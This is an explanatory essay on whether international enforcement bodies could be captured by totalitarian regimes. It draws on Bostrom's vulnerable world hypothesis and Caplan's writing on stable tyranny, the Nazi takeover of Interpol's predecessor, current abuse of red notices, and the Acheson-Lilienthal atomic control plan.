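# Global enforcement bodies and the risk of totalitarian capture

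## What enforcement powers are, and why they could be captured

A global enforcement body is an international organisation that can make even unwilling states follow a common rule. Most international organisations cannot do this. They collect information, publish advice and give governments a place to bargain, and a government that dislikes the result can often ignore it. People who want stronger bodies point to dangers that cross borders whatever any one government does: pandemics, climate change and, more recently, advanced artificial intelligence (AI). These are catastrophic risks, meaning risks of global harm, up to human extinction. Supporters argue that if one careless or defiant state can cause such harm to everyone, somebody has to be able to stop it.

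A body strong enough to overrule any government would also be worth capturing. If a dictatorship gained control of it, there might be no outside power left to take it back. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an overview by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that the world may need monitoring and enforcement to stop the misuse of powerful technologies, but that totalitarian actors could capture the power such arrangements concentrate. 80,000 Hours does not think this outcome particularly likely, but people who study catastrophic risk take it seriously because it would be very hard to reverse.

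### Enforcement, capture and lock-in

Enforcement power is a body's ability to make states comply through inspection, loss of benefits, sanctions or force, listed here from mildest to harshest. In an inspection, officials might visit a country's reactors to look for hidden work on a bomb. (Verification is the broader term for checking whether states do what they have promised, by inspection, monitoring or intelligence.) A state loses benefits when, for example, a health body withholds shared vaccines from a government that hides outbreaks. Sanctions are penalties added by the other members, such as refusing to buy the goods of a state that breaks an emissions limit. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives an example of force in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he imagines a global institution that keeps its own nuclear arsenal in case any state tries to rebuild one.

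Capture happens when one actor gains lasting control over what a body does, against the purpose for which its founders created it. The actor may be a state, a party or a single ruler. Both halves of the definition matter. A government that wins one vote has not captured anything, and neither has a coalition that runs a body firmly in the direction its founders intended. There are five main routes to capture:

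- Seizure: an actor takes over the body's offices, records or command, by force or under a legal pretext.
- Control of staff and money: an actor decides who works for the body or who pays for it, and so steers its work without changing a single rule.
- Winning votes by aid or threats: an actor buys or frightens other members until they vote its way.
- Misuse of shared tools: a government turns the body's databases, notices or inspectors to its own ends while the body stays formally independent.
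- Political change inside a leading member: a state that already has great influence over the body falls under a different kind of government, and the influence passes to the new rulers.

Voting rules make some of these routes easier and others harder. A veto, which lets one member stop a decision alone, can block an attempt to capture the body, but it can also block efforts to correct a capture that has already happened. Weighted voting gives members unequal shares of the votes, so an actor that already holds a large share has to win over fewer governments.

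How a captor uses the body depends on what kind of ruler it is. Totalitarian rulers try to control all of social life and permit no organised opposition, while authoritarian rulers suppress rivals but seek less control over the rest of society. The political scientist Juan Linz drew this distinction after living under the Franco regime in Spain, as James Loxton recounts in Persuasion's *James Loxton on Democracies and Dictators*. Linz saw that Franco's Spain, though not a democracy, differed considerably from Hitler's Germany or Stalin's Soviet Union. Scholars still dispute whether the totalitarian states form a single type at all. The online notebook *Totalitarianism, Especially Its Intellectual and Social Roots* describes the dispute and tentatively sides with those who think they do.

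The last term, lock-in, means a state of affairs that its rulers can keep in place indefinitely. Capture does not always lead to lock-in, because other states can leave a captured body, stop funding it or defeat its captor in war. The fear about global enforcement is that a strong enough body would prevent all three.

### Why some dangers seem to need a power above states

Bostrom's paper contains the most developed case for such a body. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones do some harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy. He adds that people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

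The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than 7.5 per cent of humanity.

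What Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present world order, and it has three features. States cannot watch their populations closely enough to stop every small group that plans something terrible. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Human motives also vary. Many people and governments pursue money, power or comfort, but a few actors, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if they lost a great deal themselves.

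He then sorts the possible vulnerabilities by who does the damage and why. In type 1, mass destruction becomes too easy. His example is a world in which anybody could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. The threshold for "too easy" depends on how much damage one use can do. Civilisation would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small bomb, but probably not if the same year's work gave them a pathogen that kills billions from a single release.

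In type 2a, the danger is that a few powerful actors have strong incentives to use their destructive power. During the Cold War, neither superpower could count on destroying the other's missile submarines, so neither could strike first and expect to escape retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that fired first would have suffered relatively little damage, and mutual fear might have pushed both towards firing. Bostrom thinks a race to build superintelligence (AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks) could create a similar danger. The leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to a competitor who takes bigger risks.

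In Type 2b, very many actors each do slight damage because they benefit from it, and the combined damage is ruinous. Bostrom's example is a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than the real one, so that temperatures rise by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three. Type 0 is an accident in which everyone coordinates well but wrongly judges a technology worth using. In 1954 American scientists expected their Castle Bravo bomb to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes inside would not contribute. A similar mistake about whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere would have ended human history, and a world government staffed by the same physicists would presumably have made it too.

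Bostrom considers four remedies and finds two of them weak. He thinks stopping invention everywhere is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe if it succeeded. Changing what people want does little against type 1. He guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut that risk by 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows, even to within a factor of a thousand, how many destroyers a new technology would require. Halving their number would help only in the narrow range of cases where the full number would be enough to cause the destruction and half would not.

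That leaves policing inside states and governance between them. Preventive policing as strong as Bostrom has in mind would let a state intercept almost anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. In his example, every citizen must wear a collar fitted with cameras and microphones, software monitors the feed, and officers respond to alerts. He calculates that covering the whole world would cost about 140 dollars per person each year, less than 1 per cent of world income. But policing does nothing about type 2a, where the state itself is the danger. The remedy there is a global authority that orders all states to dismantle the weapon and inspects them as intrusively as necessary.

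Preventing some dangers would require an enforcement power that can compel governments to monitor their own citizens. If five people could make a pathogen capable of killing billions, every state would have to monitor the people able to make it, because a release from one unmonitored country would be enough to kill people everywhere. Some states would refuse, perhaps because their constitutions protect privacy. Bostrom thinks even one refusal would be unacceptable in such a case, however well the state was otherwise governed.

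He also does not think the world can safely wait until the danger is obvious. Everyone accepted that the nuclear threat was real throughout the Cold War, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Negotiations between states take years, sometimes decades, but a dangerous laboratory result could be misused within days of publication.

Bostrom calls a world government a "single point of failure". If a pernicious ideology or special interest captured it, he argues, political progress might end, because the regime could forbid the experiments that would show people a better way to live. He describes a surveillance system on standby as "turnkey totalitarianism" and suggests building it so that it runs only if several independent parties consent. He leaves open how well that would work in practice. He adds that a system built carefully in a calm period might prevent a worse one from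 being built during a crisis, so building it would not necessarily raise the total risk of tyranny.

Bostrom presents this as a pro tanto reason, one that counts in favour of something but that other reasons may outweigh, rather than as a recommendation. He writes that its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he would think it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He leaves almost all the opposing arguments out of the paper and expressly declines to weigh the two sides against each other.

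Bostrom concedes in the paper that, as far as the vulnerable world hypothesis goes, a single superpower could in theory suffice if it were dominant enough to impose a stabilising scheme on everybody else in an emergency. The argument supports having a capacity to enforce but gives no reason to prefer one holder of that capacity over another. A captured world authority that kept suppressing dangerous weapons would meet the requirement, so any case against capture must rest on other grounds.

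### How totalitarian rule has ended

*The totalitarian threat*, by the economist Bryan Caplan (2008), supplies such a case. The chapter, published in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume Bostrom co-edited, treats stable world dictatorship as a catastrophe in its own right.

Caplan's *The totalitarian threat* opens by arguing that totalitarian rulers wanted to turn ordinary self-interested people into willing servants. Their governments in Russia, Germany and China killed over 100 million civilians, far more than they needed to kill to stay in power, and most of the violence served that aim. People resist being changed in this way, so the rulers had to make credible threats, and the surest way to make a threat credible is to carry it out on a massive scale. Caplan derives the usual marks of such regimes from this one goal, using a list by the historian Richard Pipes: an all-embracing official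 ideology, a single party under a leader, police terror, control of the media and the armed forces, and central command of the economy.

These regimes did not last, despite having so much power over their subjects. In extracts he posted on the economics site Econlib (2005), Caplan describes how each of them fell or changed. Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party fell from power in 1991. In China, after Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let people return to relatively normal lives and began moving towards a market economy.

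Caplan then asks whether these regimes were short-lived because of something inherent in the system or because of luck. If the cause was inherent, totalitarianism hardly counts as a global catastrophic risk, because it would end on its own. He suspects luck. A regime that nobody defeats from outside must still survive the death of its leader, and it needs successors as committed as he was. As long as freer countries exist, the regime has to keep up with them, which means letting its future leaders see how those countries work. That exposure demoralises them and weakens their belief in the system, but if the regime shuts out the outside world, it falls dangerously behind.

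A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, because it would have no rival state to lose a war to or fall behind. Its future leaders would also have no richer, freer country to compare it with. Caplan concludes that the great technological danger is anything that helps totalitarian regimes solve the problem of succession, and that the great political danger is "movement in the direction of world government".

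In a further passage from the chapter, posted on Econlib (2008), Caplan warns that overblown doomsday fears could become the rationale for world government and so lead to a different, unexpected catastrophe. He thinks the twentieth century shows that people underrate moderation and inaction. Few problems were as intolerable as they seemed at the time, and countries that waged "total war" on poverty often choked off growth and starved, while countries that did nothing about it frequently grew rich. Those who would unite the world against a threat should therefore consider whether unification is the greater threat. Caplan put the chance of a thousand-year world tyranny at 5 per cent, but added that he had never lost sleep over it.

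The psychology in this argument is plausible, since frightened publics do accept powers they would otherwise refuse. Bostrom comes close to conceding this when he writes that, after a few great cities had been destroyed, there would probably be strong public support for locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. However, the argument depends heavily on the fear being "overblown". If the danger is real, the fear is justified. Caplan's comparison with poverty does not help much, because growth can relieve poverty over decades, while an engineered pathogen would do its harm too soon for growth to help.

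### Does the record of succession bear Caplan out?

Three regimes are weak evidence for a general historical rule, and only two of them bear on succession. Nazi Germany fell with no successor regime in place, so it supports the point about foreign armies but doesn't test the point about heirs. The Soviet Union relaxed after Stalin died and China relaxed after Mao died, but the Soviet regime had earlier grown far harsher under Stalin after its founder, Lenin, died in 1924. Even after Stalin and Mao, the regimes only shifted from totalitarian towards authoritarian rule. The Soviet Communist Party ruled for another 38 years after Stalin's death in 1953, and the Chinese party still rules. The shift made an enormous difference to the people living there, but it is less reassuring about lock-in, because an authoritarian world government with no rivals might be just as hard to remove.

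North Korea is an even harder case for Caplan's account. Power passed from father to son in 1994 and to the grandson in 2011, with nothing like the relaxation that followed Stalin or Mao. The grandson reportedly spent part of his schooling in Switzerland. On Caplan's account, that much exposure to a free and prosperous country could be expected to soften his rule, but it did not. The country did seal itself off and fall far behind South Korea, as Caplan's dilemma predicts. But a regime can evidently choose isolation and poverty and still last for three generations. This makes totalitarian rule look more durable than Caplan's three examples suggest, even without a world government.

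It is also unclear whether comparison with freer countries caused the softening where it occurred. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, a reader summarizes Caplan's position as a loss of nerve among the rulers after Stalin, culminating in Gorbachev, and asks him why successors so often lost their nerve. One possible answer is that they compared their own countries with the prosperous West. Another is that the men who inherited power from Stalin had spent years in fear of arrest by the security apparatus they now ran, and had good reason to make it less deadly for people like themselves. Later leaders had risen through an established hierarchy and had comfortable positions to lose.

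The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If comparison with foreign countries caused the softening, a world government would remove that cause, and successors could stay as harsh as the rulers they replaced. If elites softened the regime to protect themselves, a totalitarian world government would tend to soften too, though perhaps more slowly. Two cases cannot settle which explanation is right, particularly since both pressures were present each time.

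*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a longer list of causes: war, resistance and failed succession plans. Under a world government, there would be no other states that might liberate its people. Resistance from within would still be possible, but rebels could no longer expect arms, money or broadcasts from abroad, and they could not flee there. The first objection in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* is that people harmed by a world government cannot "vote with their feet". These points strengthen Caplan's conclusion without relying on his theory of succession.

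The strongest part of Caplan's case is the simple point that external rivals have helped to end or contain totalitarian rule. This argument applies in full only to a world government, and few enforcement bodies come close to being one. An inspectorate that visits reactors leaves every country's army, borders and newspapers as they were. The concern grows as a body gains stronger powers. It becomes acute when the body disarms everyone else and keeps weapons for itself, because no state can then act as a rival, even if states survive in name.

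### Whether something less would do

Critics of Bostrom have mostly attacked from the other side and asked whether the dangers he describes really call for so much power. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay that appeared on LessWrong|

 and the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the case that dangerous technologies have antidotes. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems could defeat an engineered pathogen as surely as surveillance could. If every black ball has a matching white one, then the order in which people draw them decides everything, and the essay recommends drawing many at once and drawing them fast. Wide progress raises the chance that danger and antidote arrive together, and fast progress shortens the wait when the danger comes first.

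The first of these effects is real but modest. If an urn holds ten balls, one of them a danger and one its antidote, and we draw them one at a time, the danger comes out before the antidote half the time. Drawing them in pairs lowers that chance only to four in nine, and even drawing five at a time leaves it above one in four.

A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* raised a deeper difficulty, which is that discovering a protective technology is a long way from deploying it. A weapon may need to work only once, in one place, while a defence may have to work everywhere and all the time. This is partly offset by the fact that far more people want to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one. The essayist replied that the deciding factor is cost, so a virus costing five dollars per infection might call for a vaccine at one dollar a dose, and that a technology too expensive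 or too slow to counter the danger was never an antidote. This reply saves the model by narrowing the definition of an antidote, but leaves open whether such antidotes exist for every danger.

Bostrom's argument also has a definitional problem. Another commenter pointed out that a type-1 black ball is a technology that devastates civilisation by default, so anyone who assumes one has already assumed that masks and vaccines will fail. That is a fair reading of Bostrom, and it means his conclusion follows almost automatically for true black balls, but it remains an open question whether any real technology is one. Bostrom himself says that a period of vulnerability can end when protection becomes affordable, and he urges people to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. A commenter inferred that unusually strong surveillance might be needed only for a time. Caplan's argument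 casts doubt on whether a body with such powers would give them up.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* also questions whether a global authority would use its power well. A state that can prevent pandemics might not do so. If it suppresses the wrong technologies, the mistake may last a long time, with no other country free to research the antidote. Regulation can also restrict the wrong people. If an international body banned laser enrichment of uranium, companies such as GE and Hitachi would comply and North Korea might not. But this example describes a rule without enforcement, and Bostrom could reply that North Korea's defiance is the reason to want enforcement.

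*Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, adds two remedies to Bostrom's. The first is to map the space of possible technologies in advance, so that people can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. The second is to reduce totalitarianism, because it turns some of its victims into people who want to see the world destroyed. Ćirković names this effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, oppressive surveillance would help to produce the destroyers it is meant to catch. A novel is weak evidence for the size of the effect, and by Bostrom's estimate even halving the number of destroyers would remove only a small part of the risk. The argument is still a reason not to treat policing and the threat it faces as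 independent.

Narrower oversight seems a more promising alternative, and Bostrom proposes several forms of it. Laboratories could check the backgrounds of staff who handle dangerous organisms. Governments could restrict DNA synthesis to a small number of closely monitored providers instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. Bostrom thinks it may be prudent to begin with measures like these. But he cautions that they cover only particular scenarios and may protect only for a while, so they can't replace a general ability to deal with whatever dangerous technologies people invent.

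That reservation is correct, but a general ability is a lot to ask for, and its generality is what makes capture so dangerous. A body that supervises DNA synthesis can probably manage with inspectors and the threat of cutting off supplies. Whoever captured it would gain commercial secrets and perhaps a head start on a weapon, but would still face other states with armies. A body that had to stop a nuclear-armed government from striking first would need power that no government could resist, and there would then be no obvious answer to Caplan's question about who could remove its rulers.

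## The Nazi takeover of the international police commission, and Interpol today

From 1938 until 1945, Nazi Germany controlled the International Criminal Police Commission, which took the name Interpol in 1956. This is one of the clearest cases of a totalitarian state capturing an international organisation, although the commission had almost no power of its own. It had no inspectors, could not impose sanctions and employed nobody who could make an arrest.

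Police officials from 20 countries founded the Commission in Vienna in 1923 to help each other catch criminals who crossed borders. Its office passed messages between national police forces, published descriptions of wanted people and kept files on international offenders. The Commission had no money, so Austria offered to house and finance it. Austria also supplied the staff (Kurda 2024, *The Evolution of International Policing against Gypsies in Central Europe*), and Austrian police files became the core of the international records. The Austrian police therefore ran the Commission from day to day, which mattered little while Austria was a small independent country.

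### From Vienna to Berlin

*The Logic of Nazification* (Deflem, 2002) traces the takeover to two decisions by the Commission's own members. In May 1934 they accepted an Italian police official's proposal that the presidency should permanently belong to the Vienna police, and the city's police chief, Michael Skubl, became president. In London in 1937, again on an Italian suggestion, they fixed the arrangement until 1942. As a result, anyone who could appoint Vienna's police chief could also appoint the Commission's president. Italy was allied with Germany by 1937, and German officials may have prompted the second proposal, but Deflem found no direct evidence that they did.

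Meanwhile, Nazi police officials were making themselves respectable inside the Commission. They first attended one of its meetings in Copenhagen in 1935, where the members elected the SS general Kurt Daluege a vice-president. Before the meeting, Daluege had told a German police magazine that the Commission was non-political.

On 12 March 1938 German troops entered Austria. At noon that day Skubl learned at the chancellery that Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS and the German police, demanded his resignation. The Nazis imprisoned him until Allied forces freed him in 1945. In April Otto Steinhäusl, the new Nazi-approved police chief of Vienna, became president of the Commission, as the London rule required, and the members did not have to vote. Oskar Dressler, who had been secretary general since 1923, kept his post and cooperated.

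Steinhäusl died in June 1940. Under the London rule the next police chief of Vienna should have followed him, but Dressler and a group of officials, some of them Nazis, wanted Reinhard Heydrich, the chief of the German Security Police in Berlin. This time they needed the consent of two-thirds of the members. The Commission had more than 40 member states, but reportedly only 27 police officials from 15 states consented. To reach two-thirds, the group left out every country they could not contact and counted abstentions as consent. Heydrich then announced that his candidacy had "passed unanimously" and moved the headquarters to Berlin, into the offices of the German criminal police. He died in 1942, and a year later the presidency went to Ernst Kaltenbrunner because he had taken over Heydrich's police job.

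Germany was able to seize the Commission along with Vienna because a single host already ran its office, paid for it and, by rule, supplied its president. The odd care taken over the 1940 vote suggests that the Nazis still wanted the cooperation of foreign police, which they could not take by force.

### What Germany gained

The Commission got little help from the FBI, which had joined in June 1938, three months after Germany annexed Austria. Deflem attributes the timing to slow legislation rather than sympathy with the Nazis. In the spring of 1939, Commission officials asked the FBI for copies of all American passport forms, valid and cancelled, as part of a plan to fight crime by refusing and withdrawing passports. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, replied that he could not pass on individual passport records and that American law did not normally punish people in this way. On 4 December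 1941, three days before the attack on Pearl Harbor, he told his staff to stop writing to the Commission.

The FBI ended its participation with one memo, although the United States remained a member on paper. The Berlin office sent the FBI about a hundred more wanted notices after that, and in 1943 Dressler still listed England and the United States among 21 cooperating countries. A German memorandum of May 1944 recommended keeping as many countries as possible in the Commission, because the participation of enemy states might help Germany get better peace terms.

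Historians disagree about what the Nazis did with the files. The Nazi hunter Simon Wiesenthal said in 1975 that the Nazis had used the files to find fugitives and force them to inform on Jews. He later said that the files had also led the Nazis to forgers, and that the Nazis made these forgers produce foreign banknotes in the Sachsenhausen concentration camp. Deflem thinks it improbable that the Nazis used the files effectively. The Commission held fewer than 4,000 case files before the war and about 18,000 at the end, a negligible number compared with the police records Germany captured in the countries it occupied.

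Either view is hard to test because it is unclear where the files went. The American army reported finding records on 18,000 criminals in Berlin in August 1945. A Swedish police official remembered a German colleague leaving the city with a car full of files. By 1946, the Belgian police officer Florent Louwage had files in Brussels on some 4,000 criminals.

The Commission's register of Roma is more troubling, partly because the members began planning it before Hitler came to power. In 1931 their Paris conference approved compulsory registration, photographing and fingerprinting of travelling Roma, and recommended a registry in every country and an international one. The international office opened in Vienna in 1936, while Austria was still independent, to collect family trees, fingerprints and criminal records. In March 1939, with the Commission under German control, the Nazi official Karl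 Zindel asked the members to send more data and set up national registers if they had none.

Kurda finds no conclusive evidence that the Commission took part in the genocide of the Roma, though she thinks its networks may have helped. The German police had about 30,000 files of their own by 1942 and hardly needed the Commission's to deport Roma from Germany. Outside Germany, the Commission may have contributed through the national registers it had encouraged, which German police could use wherever their army arrived, but this is conjecture. It is certain, however, that police from several countries had designed the Commission's register before the Nazis took it over.

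### Rebuilding under a neutrality rule

About fifty officials from 17 countries revived the Commission in Brussels in June 1946. They moved the headquarters to Paris (it is now in Lyon) and made Louwage president, with an executive committee of five people from five countries. At first they did not invite Germany, Austria, Italy or Spain. The 1956 constitution gave Interpol its present name, and members' dues began to fund the organisation, according to INTERPOL's *How our history started*. Article 3 of the constitution strictly forbids Interpol to undertake "any intervention or activities of a political, military, religious or racial character", a rule that Kurda attributes to the Nazi takeover.

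These changes closed the route that Germany had used. The members now elect the president for a single four-year term, and no one country supplies the staff and the budget. Article 3, which obliges Interpol to turn away political cases, is harder to apply. A government that wants to catch an exile will accuse the person of fraud or terrorism, and someone at Interpol has to decide whether to believe the accusation.

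### How a red notice works

Each of Interpol's 196 member countries has a national central bureau, usually a division of its own police. Britain's is called Interpol Manchester but belongs to the National Crime Agency, as the campaign group Freedom for Eurasia points out. When a country's authorities want someone who has gone abroad, their bureau can ask the General Secretariat, Interpol's central office, to publish a red notice. A task force there checks the request against Interpol's constitution and data rules and may refuse it. If the task force approves, Interpol sends the notice to its members, asking them to locate and provisionally arrest the person, pending extradition.

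A diffusion is much the same request, but the bureau sends it directly to the countries it chooses. Interpol's staff usually review it only after it has arrived, so a foreign police force may already have acted on a bad one by the time they cancel it.

A country that receives either will typically enter the name in the database that its border officers consult. National law determines what happens when a traveller's passport produces a match. Some countries arrest people on the basis of the notice. American police must first get a warrant under American law. Other governments may just tell the requesting country where the person is. After an arrest, the requesting country still has to ask for extradition, and the arresting country's authorities decide whether to grant it.

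Neither document is an arrest warrant, because Interpol has no judges to issue one and no officers to carry one out. The only warrant comes from the requesting country and has no force outside it. Unlike the UN Security Council's blacklists, which member states must apply, a red notice is not binding, but border police sometimes treat one as a warrant. Tatlow (2026) reports in *Interpol meets in Hong Kong as regimes weaponize its powerful 'notices'* that in November 2026 two London lawyers, Ben Keith and Rhys Davies, called on governments to require a basis in their own law for any arrest made on Interpol data.

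### The case of Idris Hasan

Idris Hasan, whose official Chinese name is Yidiresi Aishan, is a Uyghur, a member of a mostly Muslim people from China's Xinjiang region. He left for Turkey in 2012 and helped fellow refugees there. China issued a warrant for him in July 2014, and Interpol published a red notice at China's request on 13 March 2017. MENA Rights Group's *Morocco frees Uyghur activist at risk of extradition to China* gives the charge, which Hasan denies, as leading or taking part in a terrorist organisation, for which he faced life in prison.

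On 19 July 2021 he flew to Casablanca, hoping to travel on and claim asylum in Europe. Border officers found the notice and arrested him. On 28 July a prosecutor asked Morocco's Court of Cassation to approve his extradition. Interpol suspended the notice the next day. On 11 August it cancelled the notice for breaking Article 3 and Article 2, which commits Interpol to the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

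A letter from Morocco to the United Nations, made public by the campaign group Safeguard Defenders, gives the reasons for the cancellation. Tibetan Review's *China’s misuse exposed as Interpol cancels red alert for Uygur man* reported that Interpol itself said only that "new information" had prompted a review. Safeguard Defenders doubts this, because the letter mentions no new information, and suspects that press attention prompted the review. But the letter is Morocco's summary of what Interpol told it, so the omission proves little. The dates are harder to explain. Interpol set up its task force for checking notices in 2016, the year before it published this one, yet the notice stood for more than four years. Staff then cancelled it less than two weeks after suspending it.

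The correction did not free Hasan. Interpol had told Morocco that suspending the notice was not meant to affect national proceedings, and on 15 December 2021 the court approved the extradition. Five days later the UN Committee against Torture asked Morocco to delay the extradition while it studied the case. In July 2024 the committee asked Morocco not to extradite him, and to release him if he faced no charges. Morocco released him on 12 February 2025. He had spent 43 months in detention, though Interpol had withdrawn the notice that led to it after about three weeks.

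### How well Interpol catches misuse

Anyone who suspects that Interpol holds data on them can write to the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files, whose decisions bind the organisation. The commission can confirm what the files contain and order corrections or deletions. In 2024 it received a record 2,586 admissible requests, up from 975 in 2017, according to Red Notice Law Journal's *Lyon, France* (2026). JURIST's *Leaked Interpol files reveal states abuse red notices to target dissidents* (2026) reported from leaked documents that the commission removed at least 322 notices that year. Dividing the removals by the requests would not give a success rate, because some people only ask whether Interpol holds data on them.

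The task force stops more cases than the review commission does. Red Notice Monitor's *Increasing number of Interpol Red Notices issued* reports that Interpol issued 15,548 red notices in 2024, and that the task force refused or cancelled 2,462 notices and diffusions, 54 per cent more than the year before. Nyman Gibson Miralis' *Deleted or cancelled Interpol notices and diffusions in 2024* lists 194 breaches of the neutrality rule, 111 breaches of Article 2, and 2,157 other problems, such as requests that did not meet the criteria. Only about one in eight therefore concerned politics or human rights. The rise could come from stricter checks or from more abuse, and the totals do not show which.

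Better evidence came from a whistleblower inside Interpol, who gave thousands of files to the BBC and the French investigative outlet Disclose. They reported on the files in January 2026. Mediafax's *Documente scurse ridică suspiciuni privind modul în care Rusia folosește Interpol*, a Romanian summary, says that about 90 per cent of Russia's requests still passed the first checks until 2024. Over a decade, at least 700 people complained to the review commission about Russian requests, and Interpol cancelled the request in more than 400 of these cases. People with a strong case are probably more likely to complain, so these figures don't show that most Russian requests were political. But the first checks evidently let through hundreds of requests that Interpol later cancelled. One of them concerned Igor Pestrikov, a metals businessman who fled Russia in 2022. During the two years that a diffusion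 against him was active, he could not rent a flat and found his bank accounts blocked.

The files also indicate that after Interpol had refused a red notice, Russian officials sometimes used its messaging system to ask foreign police directly where an exile was. National bureaus exchange tens of millions of messages through the system each year, compared with 27,525 notices and 30,015 diffusions in 2025. EJIL: Talk!'s *The Channel INTERPOL Has Chosen Not to Watch* (2026), by Charlie Magri and Ted Bromund, who work with people contesting notices, criticises Interpol for reducing its oversight of this channel. Since November 2024, the General Secretariat may not read messages between bureaus unless it is a recipient, has explicit permission or becomes aware of a possible breach. Amendments a year later also restricted the review commission. The exception for breaches is limited because staff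 who cannot look at the messages will mostly have to wait for someone else to report a breach.

Interpol denies that it puts cooperation ahead of preventing abuse. A spokesperson told Tatlow that staff carefully review every request, and the organisation says that notices regularly lead police to murderers and other serious criminals. In 2023 it said it had refused only 483 of the 23,716 wanted-person alerts issued in 2021, about 2 per cent (Euronews, 2023). The Russian cases suggest that the reviews missed a significant share of bad requests, so the low refusal rate may not mean that few requests were abusive.

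Interpol also refuses to publish the number of red notices by country, arguing that its data rules forbid it. It will not say which countries it has placed under "corrective measures", which range from closer monitoring to a suspension of services, because it argues that publicity would politicise the process and damage police work against organised crime. That argument has some merit, since Interpol wants abusive governments to keep sharing information about real criminals, but the secrecy means that nobody outside can tell whether the measures work. According to the whistleblower, Interpol quietly dropped some of its extra checks on Russia in 2025, and Magri told Tatlow that even specialist lawyers are unsure which remain.

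Interpol is still revising both its safeguards and its powers. In July 2026 it invited civil society groups to comment on the review commission's statute. A few months later its General Assembly, meeting in Hong Kong, made the silver notice a regular tool for tracing suspects' assets across borders. Keith considers the notice useful against financial crime, but easier to obtain and harder to remove than a red notice. He fears that frozen accounts could bankrupt an innocent person before any review is finished.

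### Did a weak centre limit the damage?

Deflem (2012) notes in *Interpol* that the organization has never been a supranational police force with powers of arrest. This considerably limited the damage in the 1940s, because police beyond the reach of the German army could ignore Heydrich's requests from Berlin. A commission with its own officers in forty countries would have been far more useful to the Nazis. The damage was also limited because Germany did not need the Commission in occupied Europe, where it had its own police and the national records. But the Commission's weakness had also made it easy to capture, since a body without its own money and staff can do little to resist its host.

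Interpol's weak central authority offers exiles much less protection today. A government can misuse a red notice without controlling Interpol, because police in other countries can make the arrest. Interpol's weakness even helps such a government. According to Red Notice Monitor, 45 people check more than 10,000 red notices a year, under rules that presume governments act in good faith. When they do find a mistake, nobody at Interpol can order a prison to release the victim.

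Such misuse of shared tools falls short of full capture, because China and Russia can both do it without controlling Interpol, and the review commission can still overrule them. Modestly strengthening the centre, with more reviewers, quicker decisions and the right to inspect direct messages, would probably reduce the misuse. None of these changes would give Interpol, or anyone who captured it, the power to arrest people. Only the right to inspect messages carries a real capture risk, because a future Heydrich could read what the world's police forces write to each other.

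## The Baruch Plan for an atomic authority without a veto

In June 1946, the month police officials revived their commission in Brussels, the United States proposed an international body with far greater powers. This atomic authority would own or manage all the world's uranium mines and all plants that could make material for a bomb, and no state could veto its own punishment for breaking the rules. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and governments never created the authority. Some of today's proposals for international control of AI use the plan as a precedent.

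### Why inspectors would not be enough

In January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the second most senior official at the US State Department, asked five consultants to work out how countries could control atomic energy together. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, chaired the group. The other members were J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, and three company executives. Their work is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

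Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, started from the idea most people had at the time, that states would promise not to make bombs and inspectors would check that they kept the promise. They concluded unanimously that this would fail. Much of the work needed for atomic power is also needed for a bomb, so an inspector in a lawful plant would have to judge what its operators intended. One uranium enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to keep track of scientists, and probably students, as well as check the instruments. The consultants doubted that good scientists would take such a dreary job, or that any country, including their own, would tolerate so many foreign inspectors. Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind, and might not recognize a factory that used a principle new to them.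 Each country's suspicion that its rivals were cheating would also give it a reason to cheat.

The consultants proposed that only an international authority be allowed to do three kinds of work they classed as dangerous: supplying the raw materials, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in quantity, and turning these into weapons. Countries would be forbidden to do this work for any purpose. A country that opened its own uranium mine would be in violation, and nobody would need to prove what the uranium was for. This was practical because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. The consultants wanted the authority to control no more than security required, so countries and companies would keep the safer work, such as medical tracers, small research reactors and some power stations, under licence.

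They also planned for a government seizing the authority's plants. They thought the authority could not defend its plants against the country around them, and that a United Nations guard would be little more than a token. So they proposed to spread the plants and stockpiles among many countries. If one government seized those on its soil, the others would still have theirs, and the seizure would warn everybody. This protection is useful because it does not depend on the authority being strong. However, it works by putting the beginnings of a bomb programme in several countries at once, and a seizure would probably start a race to build bombs.

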